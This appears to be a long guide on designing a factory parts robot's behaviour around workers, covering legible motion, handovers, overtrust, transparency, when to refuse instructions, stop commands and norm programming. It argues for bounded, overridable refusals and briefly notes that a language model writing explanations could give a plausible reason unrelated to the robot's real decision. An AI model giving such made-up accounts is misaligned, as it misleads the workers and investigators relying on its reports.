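Suppose two parts bins stand side by side on the rack and the robot is about to refill the right-hand one. Reaching straight for it is predictable, but for the first half of the movement an observer couldn't tell which bin the arm was heading for. Swinging out to the right first would look slightly odd but reveal the goal sooner.

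Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn legibility into a number. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so a goal seems less likely if the robot would be making a detour to reach it. After part of the movement, the observer gives a goal G this probability:

P(G | movement so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C − V_now(G)) / exp(−V_start(G))

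- P(G) is how likely she thought the goal was before the arm moved. It would be higher for a bin that she knows is nearly empty.
- C is the cost of the movement so far. The cost can be the length of the path or anything else she expects the robot to keep low.
- V_now(G) is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from the arm's current position, and V_start(G) is the lowest possible cost from where it started.
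- Z scales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The legibility of the whole movement is a weighted average of the probability she gives to the true goal, G*:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | movement up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is largest at the start, because a correct guess is more useful early. A simple choice is the time remaining.

Suppose the bins are 30 cm apart and 60 cm in front of the gripper, which starts midway between them. The worker at first thinks both are equally likely, and each 5 cm of path counts as one unit in the formula. A quarter of the way along the direct path to the right-hand bin, the gripper is 46.39 cm from that bin and 48.75 cm from the left-hand one. Everything else in the formula is the same for both bins, so only the difference of 2.36 cm, or 0.47 units, matters. The probability that the gripper is heading for the right-hand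 bin is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.47)), or about 62%.

On the alternative path, the gripper moves diagonally for the first quarter, until it is in line with the right-hand bin, and then goes straight ahead. Both movements take the same time.

| Share of the movement completed | Weight | Direct path | Path that swings right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 3 | 62% | 86% |
| Half | 2 | 79% | 92% |
| Three quarters | 1 | 95% | 98% |
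| Legibility (weighted average) | | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The second path is only about 7% longer than the direct one, but it is less predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole path's predictability as exp(−C), which gives the second path about 42% of the direct path's score.

The factory could also move the bins. If they were 60 cm apart, the direct path would have a legibility of about 0.91, with no change to the robot's software.

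### Does legible movement help?

In an online experiment with 432 participants, Dragan and Srinivasa showed videos of a dot, a robot called HERB and a person reaching for one of two objects. People correctly guessed the goal sooner when the movement was designed to be legible, although the effect was small. The path designed to be predictable matched people's expectations for the dot and the person but not for HERB. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, and each described a different movement. One thought its hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. An unfamiliar robot may therefore have no movement that everybody finds predictable, which is another reason to let workers watch the parts robot before they work beside it.

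In a second experiment, exaggerating the robot's movement made its goal clearer only up to a point. Halfway through the most exaggerated movement, viewers were less confident about the goal than with a moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was going for neither object.

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, provides the best evidence on shared work. Eighteen people worked with a robot to fill tea orders. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% faster with legible movement than with predictable movement. When the cups were far apart, the type of movement made no difference.

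The orders as a whole weren't completed significantly faster, partly because some participants looked back to check that they had guessed correctly. Twelve of the 18 still preferred the legible robot. They also tended to rate its movements as more predictable, apparently because it was easier to work with. In a follow-up where people watched without having to guess the goal, about 70% said the direct movement was closer to what they had expected.

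Legible movement is useful when a worker has to respond to the robot's goal and doesn't already know what it is. If a robot delivering parts always leaves the tray in the same place, the worker already knows the goal, and a plain, direct movement is better. Newer methods learn legible movement from data, but *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) notes that one prominent example still needs manual tuning and ignores how ambiguous the scene is. Legible movement also doesn't help someone who can't see it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends testing robots with blocked views, delays and ambiguous goals.

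### Handing over a tray

A handover is harder to coordinate than a reach because the robot and the worker must both act on the same object at the same time and place. It can fail at any of six steps: approach, signal, offer, grip, release and withdrawal.

The parts robot can startle the worker by approaching fast or from behind. *Object Handovers*, a research review by Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues (2020), cites evidence that slower movement causes the receiver less stress. People usually pass things roughly midway between them, so the robot should stop close enough that neither side has to stretch.

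Next, the robot has to signal that it is offering the tray and not just carrying it. If the signal is unclear, the worker may wait for a hand-over that isn't coming or grab the tray too early. In *Using Spatial and Temporal Contrast for Fluent Robot-Human Hand-overs* (2011), Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues found that a clear change in timing stopped people from reaching too soon. The parts robot could hold the tray close to its body, pause, and then extend its arm in one movement.

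Robots with heads can also use their gaze. *Meet Me Where I'm Gazing* (Moon, Troniak and colleagues, 2014) found that human-like gaze can improve the timing of a handover. But people mostly watch the robot's hand, and *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers* reports that it was surprisingly difficult to draw their attention to its face. A light on the gripper is therefore probably a better signal than gaze.

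A robot can offer an object the wrong way round. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for handing over tools such as screwdrivers and hammers. An AI model generates pictures of hands using the tool, and the robot picks the one most like the receiver's hand and turns the tool to match. In a study with 12 people, the method produced 2.67 times as many handovers that needed no adjustment as an earlier method did. However, participants didn't find the robot's timing or movement significantly better. A tray is simpler, since the robot only needs to leave the handles free.

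The most difficult steps are the grip and the release, because the robot has to distinguish a firm grip from an accidental touch. A hand that brushes the tray from below can produce the same force as one that is lifting it. Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, compared three rules in 120 handovers each, with 12 people and 30 rigid objects:

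| When the robot lets go | Success rate | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| It feels a force of more than 1 newton | 67.5% | Drops the object at the first touch |
| The person carries about 80% of the weight | 65.0% | Drops light objects and holds on to heavy ones |
| It moves the object slightly up and down and feels resistance both ways | 97.5% | Sometimes takes too long |

The second rule resembles the one in the factory's ethical risk assessment, which has the gripper hold on until the worker is carrying the weight. That measure against misplaced trust now looks inadequate. The participants wore blindfolds, so workers who can see would probably drop less, but the factory should still consider the third rule. Even with a 97.5% success rate, one handover in 40 fails, which is a good reason to keep heavy trays on the rack.

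Some robots also let go after a fixed time. The robot in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) released an object when someone pulled with 3 newtons of force, or ten seconds after it asked the person to take it. On a factory floor, a robot with this timer could drop a tray on the foot of a worker who had turned away. If nobody takes the tray, the parts robot should draw back and put it on the rack.

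While the arm withdraws, the worker is probably looking at the tray or thinking about her next task. *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers* warns that people may miss signals that come after the transfer. The arm should therefore slowly retrace its path and not depend on her noticing a warning.

### Passing people in an aisle

People passing a robot in an aisle mostly need to know which side it will take. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk up and down a hallway while a robot came the other way. They tested five versions of the robot. One signalled its destination through its movement, three signalled which side it would pass on, and one avoided collisions without signalling anything.

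Signalling the destination did not help, because anyone could see that the robot was going to the other end. When the robot signalled its destination, it was settled that it and the person would pass at a comfortable distance only about 0.1 seconds before they were closest, compared with 0.3 seconds when the robot signalled nothing and 1.2 to 1.6 seconds when it signalled a side. People also moved more smoothly with the robots that signalled a side, and rated them as more competent if they adapted to the side the person seemed to prefer.

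Even the most accommodating robot did only 23% of the work of avoiding a collision, and the people did the rest. The factory has decided that its robot should stop when it meets someone, but if it stopped in the middle of the aisle, the electrician would have to guess which way to go. The robot should first move to its own side, early enough for people to notice, and then stop.

The right distance depends partly on the robot's size. Goyal and colleagues treated 0.8 metres between the centres of robot and person as comfortable. If the robot were 60 cm wide and the person 50 cm, the gap between them would be only 25 cm. However, people find very wide detours inefficient. The factory should try a few distances in its own aisles, within the safety limits.

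A robot's clear movements may help people even when they are distracted. Goyal and colleagues had another 45 people listen to a recording and answer questions while they walked. Their movements were again smoother with a robot that signalled a side, though the difference was statistically significant for only one of the two versions tested. Their ratings of the robots didn't differ, so the benefit would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone. Most participants in both groups were young people who knew something about robots, so other people, such as an electrician carrying a ladder, might react differently.

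### Interruptions use up attention

A robot can also signal too much. *Considering human/machine interactions*, Menon's guidance from the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, explains why this is dangerous with the example of a robot that helps someone at home. The robot can warn that the oven is on, but the person has to turn it off, so the warning is useless if they have stopped listening.

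Menon calls the robot's standing with its user "social credibility", meaning how well it follows the norms of its surroundings, including how often and how urgently it interrupts. An inappropriate interruption lowers this credibility, and better behaviour can restore it. If it falls below a "disengagement threshold", the person may ignore the robot or switch it off. Menon cites research in which drivers wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed it was helpful.

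Menon proposes that the robot give up some of its less important messages when its credibility is low. It can skip them, delay them, make them quieter or approach more slowly, so that people still respond to a safety warning. The guidance gives no figure for how low credibility must be before the robot does this, and a factory would have to find its own signs that workers are losing patience, such as how often they look up when the robot beeps.

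The parts robot, for example, might beep on arrival 30 times a shift at each bench. If it used the same beep to warn of a dangerous fault that occurred once in 20 shifts, only one beep in about 600 would matter, and workers would have good reason to ignore it. The robot should show a light when it arrives and keep a distinct, loud sound for danger. Someone also has to stop other departments from later adding messages they consider important.

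Menon also cites evidence that people are more willing to switch off a robot they see as a mere machine. Making the parts robot seem more alive would still be a mistake, because it could lead people to trust the robot too much.

### Trust beyond the robot's competence

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) reports the best-known experiment on excessive trust. A robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room and circled before finding the right one. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participants had come in through a door marked with exit signs, but the robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit at the back. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it make mistakes.

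The researchers also tested more obvious robot failures with a few more people. Even when the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible exit, most of that small group didn't leave the way they had come in.

The participants may have had good reasons to follow the robot. It was labelled as an emergency guide, and a back exit away from the smoke might have been the better choice. Most participants were students, who could reasonably assume that a university wouldn't put them in danger. The experiment also had no comparison group that followed a person or a sign, so we can't tell whether people trusted the robot more than they would have trusted any other guide.

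A later field experiment avoided some of these problems because people didn't know that they were taking part. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth and colleagues (2017) had a robot ask passers-by to let it into a locked student dormitory. Three of 16 people who were alone did so. When the robot posed as a food delivery robot, 16 of 21 let it in. The samples were small, but the results suggest that a plausible role can lead people to trust a robot without evidence that it is trustworthy.

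In the tea experiment, most participants were surprisingly comfortable beside a robot arm that moved erratically. Dragan and colleagues suggest that the laboratory setting may have led participants to trust the arm too much. Workers could also trust the parts robot too much, assuming that somebody has checked everything it does.

Seeing a robot fail once may not stop people from overestimating it, so a factory shouldn't rely on experience or a warning in the manual. It should make the robot's limits visible when they matter. For example, a light could turn green only when the robot's sensors have detected the person in front of it. The robot must still be safe if the person ignores the light or the light fails.

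### Human-like form and speech

Human-like features can make a robot easier to understand. Ortenzi and colleagues report that people find natural, human-like arm positions easier to read, and that they reach for an object sooner when the robot uses its gaze well. But Onnasch and Roesler note that people also expect more of a robot that looks human. If a humanoid turns its head towards a worker, she will probably assume that it has seen her, even if its cameras are in its chest and something is blocking them. Its head should turn towards her only when its sensors have detected her.

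Speech can also suggest abilities that a robot lacks. A robot that says "Here is your tray" sounds as if it could understand the reply "Not there, that's wet paint", and if it can't, it will put the tray in the paint. According to Ortenzi and colleagues, speech can also make coordination worse when people have to look and listen at the same time. The parts robot would do better with a light or a few fixed phrases that don't invite an answer.

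### How much to explain, and to whom

The Machinery Regulation requires some robots to communicate their planned actions, but not everyone needs the same explanation. IEEE 7001, a voluntary 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, distinguishes five audiences: users, the general public (including bystanders), people who certify safety, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal disputes. It defines levels of transparency from 0, meaning none, to 5 for each audience separately. For users, the levels are roughly as follows:

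| Level | What users get | Example for the parts robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information about how the system works, with example situations | A card at each bench shows what the robot does if a worker's hands are busy |
| 2 | Interactive training | A new worker practises a handover in a simulation |
| 3 | A brief explanation of what the system just did, on request | She presses "Why?" and reads "Waiting: aisle blocked" |
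| 4 | An explanation of what it would do in a given situation, on request | She asks what it will do if she leaves the old tray on the rack |
| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user and the situation | A display gives a new worker more detail than an experienced one |

Under the standard, whoever specifies the system chooses the level. A factory could ask for level 3 for its workers and a higher level for accident investigators, who have more time and need to know why the robot acted as it did. The electrician will never take the training and will have to rely on signs.

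A higher level of explanation isn't always better. Continuous explanation could distract a worker who is driving a screw, and she may trust the robot more just because it explains itself fluently. A language model writing the explanations could also give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the robot's decision. The "Why?" button should therefore show the reason recorded in the robot's log, or "Reason unknown" if the log doesn't contain one.

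## Handling instructions and refusals

A robot should carry out some instructions, query those that are unclear, and decline others. The parts robot's role specification lists who may give it which instructions, but an authorised person can still ask for something impossible, badly timed or dangerous.

### Five conditions for accepting an instruction

Most robots that can turn down an instruction do so because they don't know how to carry it out or aren't able to. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, argue that as robots become more capable, people will also ask them for things that they can do but shouldn't. They list five conditions that an instruction has to meet:

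1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
2. Capacity: the robot is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: the robot can do it right now.
4. Social role and obligation: the robot's role obliges it to do this for this person.
5. Permissibility: doing it wouldn't violate any ethical or social principle.

Suppose the parts robot gets three instructions in one morning. A worker finds the wrong screws in her tray and asks for the long ones. A visiting electrician asks it to carry a toolbox to the fuse box. The technician tells it to go through the gap behind bench 3, where a mechanic's legs are sticking out from under a conveyor.

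| Condition | Worker: bring the long screws | Electrician: carry my toolbox | Technician: go behind bench 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Met | Met, since the fuse box is on its map | Met |
| Capacity | Met | Met, since the toolbox is light | Met, since the gap is usually wide enough |
| Priority and timing | Not yet, because it has a tray for bench 6 | Met | Met |
| Role and obligation | Met, since workers may report a wrong part | Not met, since a visitor may only stop it | Met |
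| Permissibility | Met | Met | Not met, since it could run over the mechanic's legs |
| Response | Accept, and come after bench 6 | Decline, and refer to the dispatcher | Decline, and warn the technician |

The robot should respond differently to each failure. The worker only has to wait, so the robot should tell her when it will come. It should refer the electrician to the dispatcher, who can send someone with a trolley. The technician has the authority to set the route but probably doesn't know about the mechanic, so the robot should mention the mechanic at once.

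The role specification doesn't include refusals among the signals it allows, so they need to be added. The robot could show them on the display it uses to answer the "Why?" button.

### Taking someone's word for it

In Briggs and Scheutz's software, a robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to, unless it is permitted to decline. A supervisor can oblige the robot to do anything except what the programmers have reserved for an administrator, much as only the production manager can change the parts robot's role. The demonstration's one ethical principle permits a robot to decline anything that could harm someone, including itself. A factory needs a stricter principle that requires the robot to decline if a person could get hurt.

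Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the software on Nao, a small humanoid robot, which stood at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no support ahead, so it declined and said why. The person repeated the order, and the robot answered that walking forward was unsafe. It walked forward after the person promised to catch it and gave the order again.

IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that this reverses the priority of Asimov's second and third laws, since the robot disobeys a person to protect itself. The published rules allow an exception to the safety rule but include no check that the person can keep the promise. That was acceptable in the demonstration because only the robot would have fallen. The missing check matters more in a workplace. If the technician tells the parts robot that the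 mechanic will move his legs, the mechanic bears the risk. The robot should therefore wait until its own sensors show that the gap is clear, regardless of who made the promise.

The demonstration shows that the approach can work, but Briggs and Scheutz had not yet tested it with users, and they had written the explanations by hand for each kind of failure.

### Questions that imply consent

If a worker asks for a long screw and the store has two lengths, the robot should ask which she means, since asking takes less time than delivering the wrong one. But a clarifying question also implies that the robot is willing to carry out at least one of the options it mentions, which is a problem when it should refuse them all.

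Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested this with 58 people, who watched videos of the humanoid robot Pepper in a laboratory. Half saw a person tell Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper asked whether to knock over the left or right one. The other half saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Before and after watching, everyone rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it.

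Both ratings rose by about one standard deviation more in the group that saw the request to knock over the computer. The Bayes factors were 331 and 310, so the results were more than 300 times as likely if the two videos differed in their effect as if they didn't.

This is strong evidence that the videos had different effects, but weaker evidence that the robot's question caused the difference. As Jackson and Williams acknowledge, the person's request alone might have caused it. A third group that heard the request but saw no reply from the robot would have helped to settle this. The ratings also came straight after a ten-second video, so they don't show that anyone would behave differently.

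Still, the precaution takes little effort. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, propose that a robot should check whether each possible meaning of an unclear instruction is acceptable before it replies. Suppose a member of the crew that skips the lock tells the parts robot to restart with its arm unlocked. Asking "Now, or after this tray?" would suggest that an unlocked restart is acceptable. Neither meaning is acceptable, so the robot should decline without asking.

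### How firmly to refuse

A refusal can be too harsh or too mild for the request. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) showed 58 people videos in which the robot Pepper taught two students Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether the absent student's wallet had money in it. Pepper replied either with a question, such as whether the student should really be asking that, or with a rebuke that ended "It's wrong!"

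| Request | Reply with a question | Reply with a rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint | About right | Much too harsh, and people liked the robot less |
| Looking in the wallet | Perhaps too mild, but people liked the robot no less | About right |

There was overwhelming evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint but only fairly weak evidence that the question was too mild for the wallet, so Jackson and colleagues conclude that designers who are unsure should choose the milder reply. Neither reply changed how acceptable people thought it was for the robot to comply, perhaps because neither suggested that the robot would.

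Zhu et al. take the firmer position that a robot should object when someone proposes to violate a shared moral norm, and should rebuke and blame the person if necessary, even if that is impolite. This might suit a request to search someone's wallet. At work, though, a dangerous instruction is more often a mistake than deliberate wrongdoing. The technician who doesn't know about the mechanic would reasonably resent a lecture and needs a fact instead, such as "Person on the floor behind bench 3".

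A robot can refuse mildly and still be direct. Mott's doctoral dissertation, *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts* (2024), reports in-person and online experiments in which people liked indirect politeness less. Mott recommends that robots use only some of the ways people soften a refusal. The parts robot could tell the electrician, "I carry parts only. Please ask the dispatcher", which is polite enough and takes two seconds to read.

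### Citing a rule or citing a role

Most software for ethical refusals relies on rules that apply to everyone, an approach called deontological. In 2019, Wen, Jackson and colleagues proposed that robots could refer to roles instead, drawing on Confucian role ethics. In this tradition, people's duties come from their roles towards each other, such as parent and child, and people become good by living those roles well in everyday life, reflecting on how they do so and helping others do the same.

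A robot asked to help a student cheat might refuse by citing a rule ("because cheating is wrong") or a role ("because a good classmate should not do that"). Citing a role leaves the listener to work out why a good classmate wouldn't help, and supporters of this approach hope that the reflection will have a more lasting effect. *The Confucian Matador* (Williams, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) extends the role-based approach to how a robot should reason and act, as well as what it should say.

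There is little evidence of a lasting effect. In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, Wen, Kim and colleagues ran four experiments with 316 online workers, who counted words such as "a" and "the" in short texts. Between two rounds of counting, a robot on video told some workers that they were obliged to provide good data if they accepted payment. It told others that a good paid participant helps researchers by providing good data, and only thanked the rest.

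The researchers expected the rule to work better in such a short encounter, but it never clearly did. The wording made no clear difference in 14 of 16 comparisons. In the other two, the reminder about roles did best, improving attitudes to careful work in one experiment and accuracy in another. Two successes out of 16 could easily be luck. The experiments also tested reminders rather than refusals.

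A factory should also hesitate to use such reminders. If a robot told a worker that "a good assembly worker doesn't keep parts waiting", it would sound like the manager speaking through the robot. If the robot mentions a role at all, it should be the robot's own.

### Which reason to give

Wen, Han and Williams studied refusals in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*. Each of 120 people watched four videos in which a robot turned down a request, either without giving a reason or by explaining the situation, its role, or both. In a machine shop, for example, someone asked for Sam's toolbox. The robot could explain that Sam was using it, or that "a good teammate should not take away another teammate's toolbox".

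Refusals without a reason generally did worst. People trusted the robot less, thought it less intelligent and were less confident that they understood its decisions. Which reason worked best depended on the robot's role:

| Robot's role | Request | Most effective reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Tell Riley, its supervisor, to take out the rubbish | Its role |
| Teacher | Give a student an answer during an exam | The situation |
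| Teammate | Bring the toolbox that Sam is using | Either |
| Friend | Keep a meeting secret from Alex | Little difference |

In both cases, the better reason seems to be the one that made sense of the refusal. In the office, the robot described the situation by explaining that it was in the workplace, which is a reason only if the listener knows that Riley is its supervisor. In the exam, citing its role as a teacher suggested that it could have given the answer if it had been someone else. This explanation is simpler than a rule that subordinates should talk about roles and teachers about situations.

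Giving both reasons did well in every role where the reason mattered much, but the combined refusal about the toolbox is 35 words long. A factory robot should instead give only the reason the listener lacks. The electrician may not know the robot's role, so the robot should mention it. The technician knows the role but not that the mechanic is on the floor, so the robot should mention the mechanic.

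Some requests are both wrong and beyond the robot's ability. In a 2025 paper, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, had 97 people watch someone tell a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations and chose the best refusal each time:

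| Reason in the refusal | Choices (of 291) |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| None | 20 |

About 89% of the choices included the moral reason, and neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the task made a difference. Some participants thought that mentioning the robot's poor aim weakened the moral point, while others wanted people to know what the robot couldn't do. Participants already knew the robot's abilities and thought all the requests were wrong, so the results might differ for a less obviously wrong request.

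This result exposes a weakness in checking the five conditions in order. Briggs and Scheutz's software checks knowledge first, and if the robot doesn't know how to do something, it says so and checks nothing else. Someone who told such a robot to disable a colleague's safety sensor might hear only that it didn't know how, and then offer to teach it. The software can check the conditions in any order, but if an instruction is dangerous, the robot should always give that as a reason.

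### Insults, abuse and distress

People sometimes insult robots, or insult each other in front of them. Mott asked 40 people online to imagine their first day designing behaviour for a team of humans and robots, and to judge how a robot should respond to sexist remarks. They largely agreed that a good response helps the speaker learn. An attack ends the conversation, while an apology shifts the blame to the robot and suggests to women nearby that the remark was acceptable. A few would accept harshness if the speaker could not be persuaded or someone needed protection.

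Participants disagreed about who should respond. Some thought everyone on a team shares the duty, while others left it to leaders, and even people who saw robots as quite human-like didn't always want them to join in. This disagreement is probably more useful to a factory than the preferred wording, because it shows that some members of almost any crew would not welcome a robot that corrects people's language. Such a robot would also have to listen to every conversation within range, and participants in Mott's later experiments themselves raised the worry about surveillance.

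The parts robot should therefore not judge what people say to each other. If a worker insults it, no one needs an apology, and it can carry on with its deliveries. If someone kicks it or grabs its arm, it should stop moving, as it would for any unexpected contact, and call the technician. If someone tells it to skip a colleague's bench until she apologises, it should decline, because the dispatcher decides the order of deliveries. Its display should give that reason plainly, as it would for any other request to change the order. The person who handles complaints can deal with the bullying, and workers need to know who that is.

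Distress is even harder for a robot to handle. Mott interviewed therapists who used remotely operated robots with children and found that they constantly adapted to moods and events that no one had planned for. A robot acting alone might mistake a frightened child for an excited one. Mott recommends keeping such robots under a therapist's control. The parts robot is not trained to comfort people, so if it meets a worker in tears, the kindest thing it can do is leave the tray on the rack and go.

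### Why a stop command must always work

A robot should obey a stop command without first checking the five conditions. A needless stop delays work by perhaps a minute, but somebody could lose a finger if the robot ignores a necessary one. The person giving the command may also have seen something that the robot's sensors missed, so the robot cannot judge whether the command is justified.

For the same reason, the stop function shouldn't depend on the software that interprets and weighs other instructions. If that software controlled whether the robot obeyed a stop command, a fault in it could also keep people from stopping the robot to correct the fault. Workers also need a stop button within reach, because the robot may not recognise a spoken command. The software in Pineda and colleagues' study had difficulty recognising some people's accents, and a worker whose sleeve is caught may not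 speak clearly.

People could misuse the stop button, for instance to get a rest. Their manager can talk to them about it, and such misuse is a much smaller problem than a robot that sometimes doesn't stop. The role specification is rightly stricter about restarting the robot, because a mistaken restart can hurt someone.

### Withdrawing permission in mid-task

People sometimes want a robot to abandon a task when nothing dangerous is happening. For example, a dispatcher might cancel a delivery just as a worker takes hold of the tray. If the robot's arm froze, the worker would be left holding one end of the tray. If the gripper opened at once, the tray could fall, and if the arm pulled back, it would drag the worker with it.

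Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine Automation World, distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. An action can be perfectly safe and no longer authorised, and stopping halfway can create a danger of its own. The factory should therefore approve a safe end state for each stage of a task in advance:

| When the dispatcher cancels | What the parts robot does |
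|---|---|
| It is driving with the tray | Pulls to the side of the aisle and waits for a new order |
| It is holding out the tray and nobody has touched it | Draws the tray back and puts it on its own shelf |
| The worker has hold of the tray | Completes the handover, then withdraws the arm |
| The arm is empty and withdrawing | Folds the arm |

If anyone presses stop at any of these stages, the arm still stops at once. A humanoid carrying a heavy crate with a worker would need a similar plan, probably to lower the crate to the floor with her before letting go.

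A robot that completes the handover keeps acting for a second or two after losing permission to deliver. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording who approved the exit, what authority the robot had throughout and how quickly the withdrawal of permission reached its motors. Without this record, nobody could tell whether the robot made an approved exit or ignored the dispatcher.

Gill-Lakhowal also recommends testing a robot by withdrawing permission at random points. This is a good way to find stages nobody thought of, but it can miss short stages. If the robot and worker both hold the tray for half a second of a one-minute delivery, 100 random tests have about a 43% chance of never hitting that moment. The factory should add tests aimed at that moment.

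### Does a refusing robot usurp human authority?

Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, consider it critical that robots can reject commands that might harm people. A robot that obeyed everyone would give each person power over everyone else nearby, such as a mechanic working under a conveyor. Some people will still find it alarming that a machine can refuse an order. IEEE Spectrum raises the worry that refusals set a dangerous precedent, but replies that nobody could realistically expect robots to obey everyone they meet, since computers don't either.

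The interviewer in Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No* compared such robots to soldiers, who must follow orders but also use judgement about illegal ones. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a soldier who refuses an order makes that decision and is responsible for it, whereas people are responsible for whatever a robot does. When the parts robot refuses the technician, it applies a rule that the safety engineer approved, so the technician's dispute is really with the engineer, who isn't there.

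That absence is the best argument for the objection, because the safety engineer couldn't foresee everything and the person at the scene may know better. Suppose that in a fire alarm the robot pulls to the side of the aisle, as its specification requires, and parks in front of an emergency exit. A worker rightly tells it to move, but it refuses because the only free space is outside the marked aisles, where the rule wrongly forbids it to go.

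Refusals therefore need limits. The robot should refuse only for reasons that someone has written down, give the reason, and name a person who can overrule it or change the rule. If the refusal concerns the order of deliveries, that person is the dispatcher, who can answer within a minute. A minute is too long in an emergency, so anyone should be able to unlock the wheels by hand and push the robot aside. A few refusals should have no override, such as the refusal to restart with the arm unlocked, because overruling it would put someone else's fingers at risk.

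Arnold and Scheutz add that when people's interests conflict, a robot may do better to withdraw entirely than to act in place of the people or institutions that represent those interests. For example, if two team leaders give the parts robot opposite instructions, it should tell both of them and the dispatcher, and leave them to resolve the disagreement.

The objection also applies to whoever writes the rules. Wen, Han and Williams warn that the norms in such systems may represent only the values of people in power. A manager could program the parts robot to refuse every request that slows the line and call this a safety measure. The workers' representative should therefore be able to read the list of reasons for refusal. The factory should also record, without names, how often the robot refuses for each reason and how often someone overrules it. If people overrule 15 of the 20 refusals made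 for one reason, the rule is probably wrong.

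## Programming norms and testing the result

The group in the factory has decided how the parts robot should behave, but nobody has yet programmed the robot to follow those decisions. A programmer could turn each norm into an explicit rule, or the robot could use an AI model that assesses each situation using written principles. Explicit rules suit a robot with a narrow role, while an AI model works better in situations that nobody listed. Both approaches can fail in ways that only testing will reveal.

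### Norms as explicit rules

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, describe norms in a form that a computer can use. Each norm has a context, an action, a status (required, allowed or forbidden) and a strength. Three of the parts robot's norms could look like this:

| Norm | Context | Action | Status | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Someone is in the aisle ahead | Drive on | Forbidden | 1.0 |
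| Delivery | A bench is about to run out of parts | Take it a tray | Required | 0.7 |
| Quiet | A worker at a wiring bench is looking down | Approach her bench | Forbidden | 0.4 |

The strengths follow the group's order of priority, which puts safety above role duties and role duties above local norms.

Suppose a worker at a wiring bench is studying a diagram and has only a few screws left. The delivery norm requires the robot to go to her bench, and the quiet norm forbids it. The program should first look for an action that breaks neither norm, but here there isn't one. The delivery norm has a strength of 0.7 and the quiet norm 0.4, so the robot delivers. If a cleaner steps into the aisle during the delivery, the robot stops because the safety norm outweighs the delivery norm.

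The program should compare the strongest norm that each option would break, and consider weaker norms only to settle a tie. Adding up the strengths of all the norms an option would break can be dangerous. Suppose two benches are about to run out when the cleaner steps into the aisle. Stopping would break the delivery norm twice, for a total of 1.4, and driving on would break the safety norm once, for 1.0, so a robot that minimised the total would drive at the cleaner.

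The main advantage of explicit rules is that people can check them. The workers' representative can read the list, and the robot's log can record which norm determined each decision.

Their main weakness is the context column, because the robot's sensors have to detect whatever is in it. "Looking down" is a substitute for "concentrating", and Miller's doubts about such substitutes apply here, since a worker also looks down to tie her shoe. The list will never be complete, and it gets harder to check as it grows, because three norms form only three pairs that could clash, but 40 form 780.

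### Norms as principles for an AI model

In 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws "are in English". Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues point out in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) that this is no longer an obstacle. They put a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language, at the start of the instructions to the AI model that controls a robot. The model then checks whether a proposed action would violate any rules.

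Software can also write the constitution. The process starts with a picture of an ordinary home or office. An AI model suggests a change that makes the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edits the picture. The model then generates several roles for a robot in that scene, writes good and bad instructions for each role, and drafts rules against the bad ones. A further step amends rules that are too crude. Amending one constitution this way raised its agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%.

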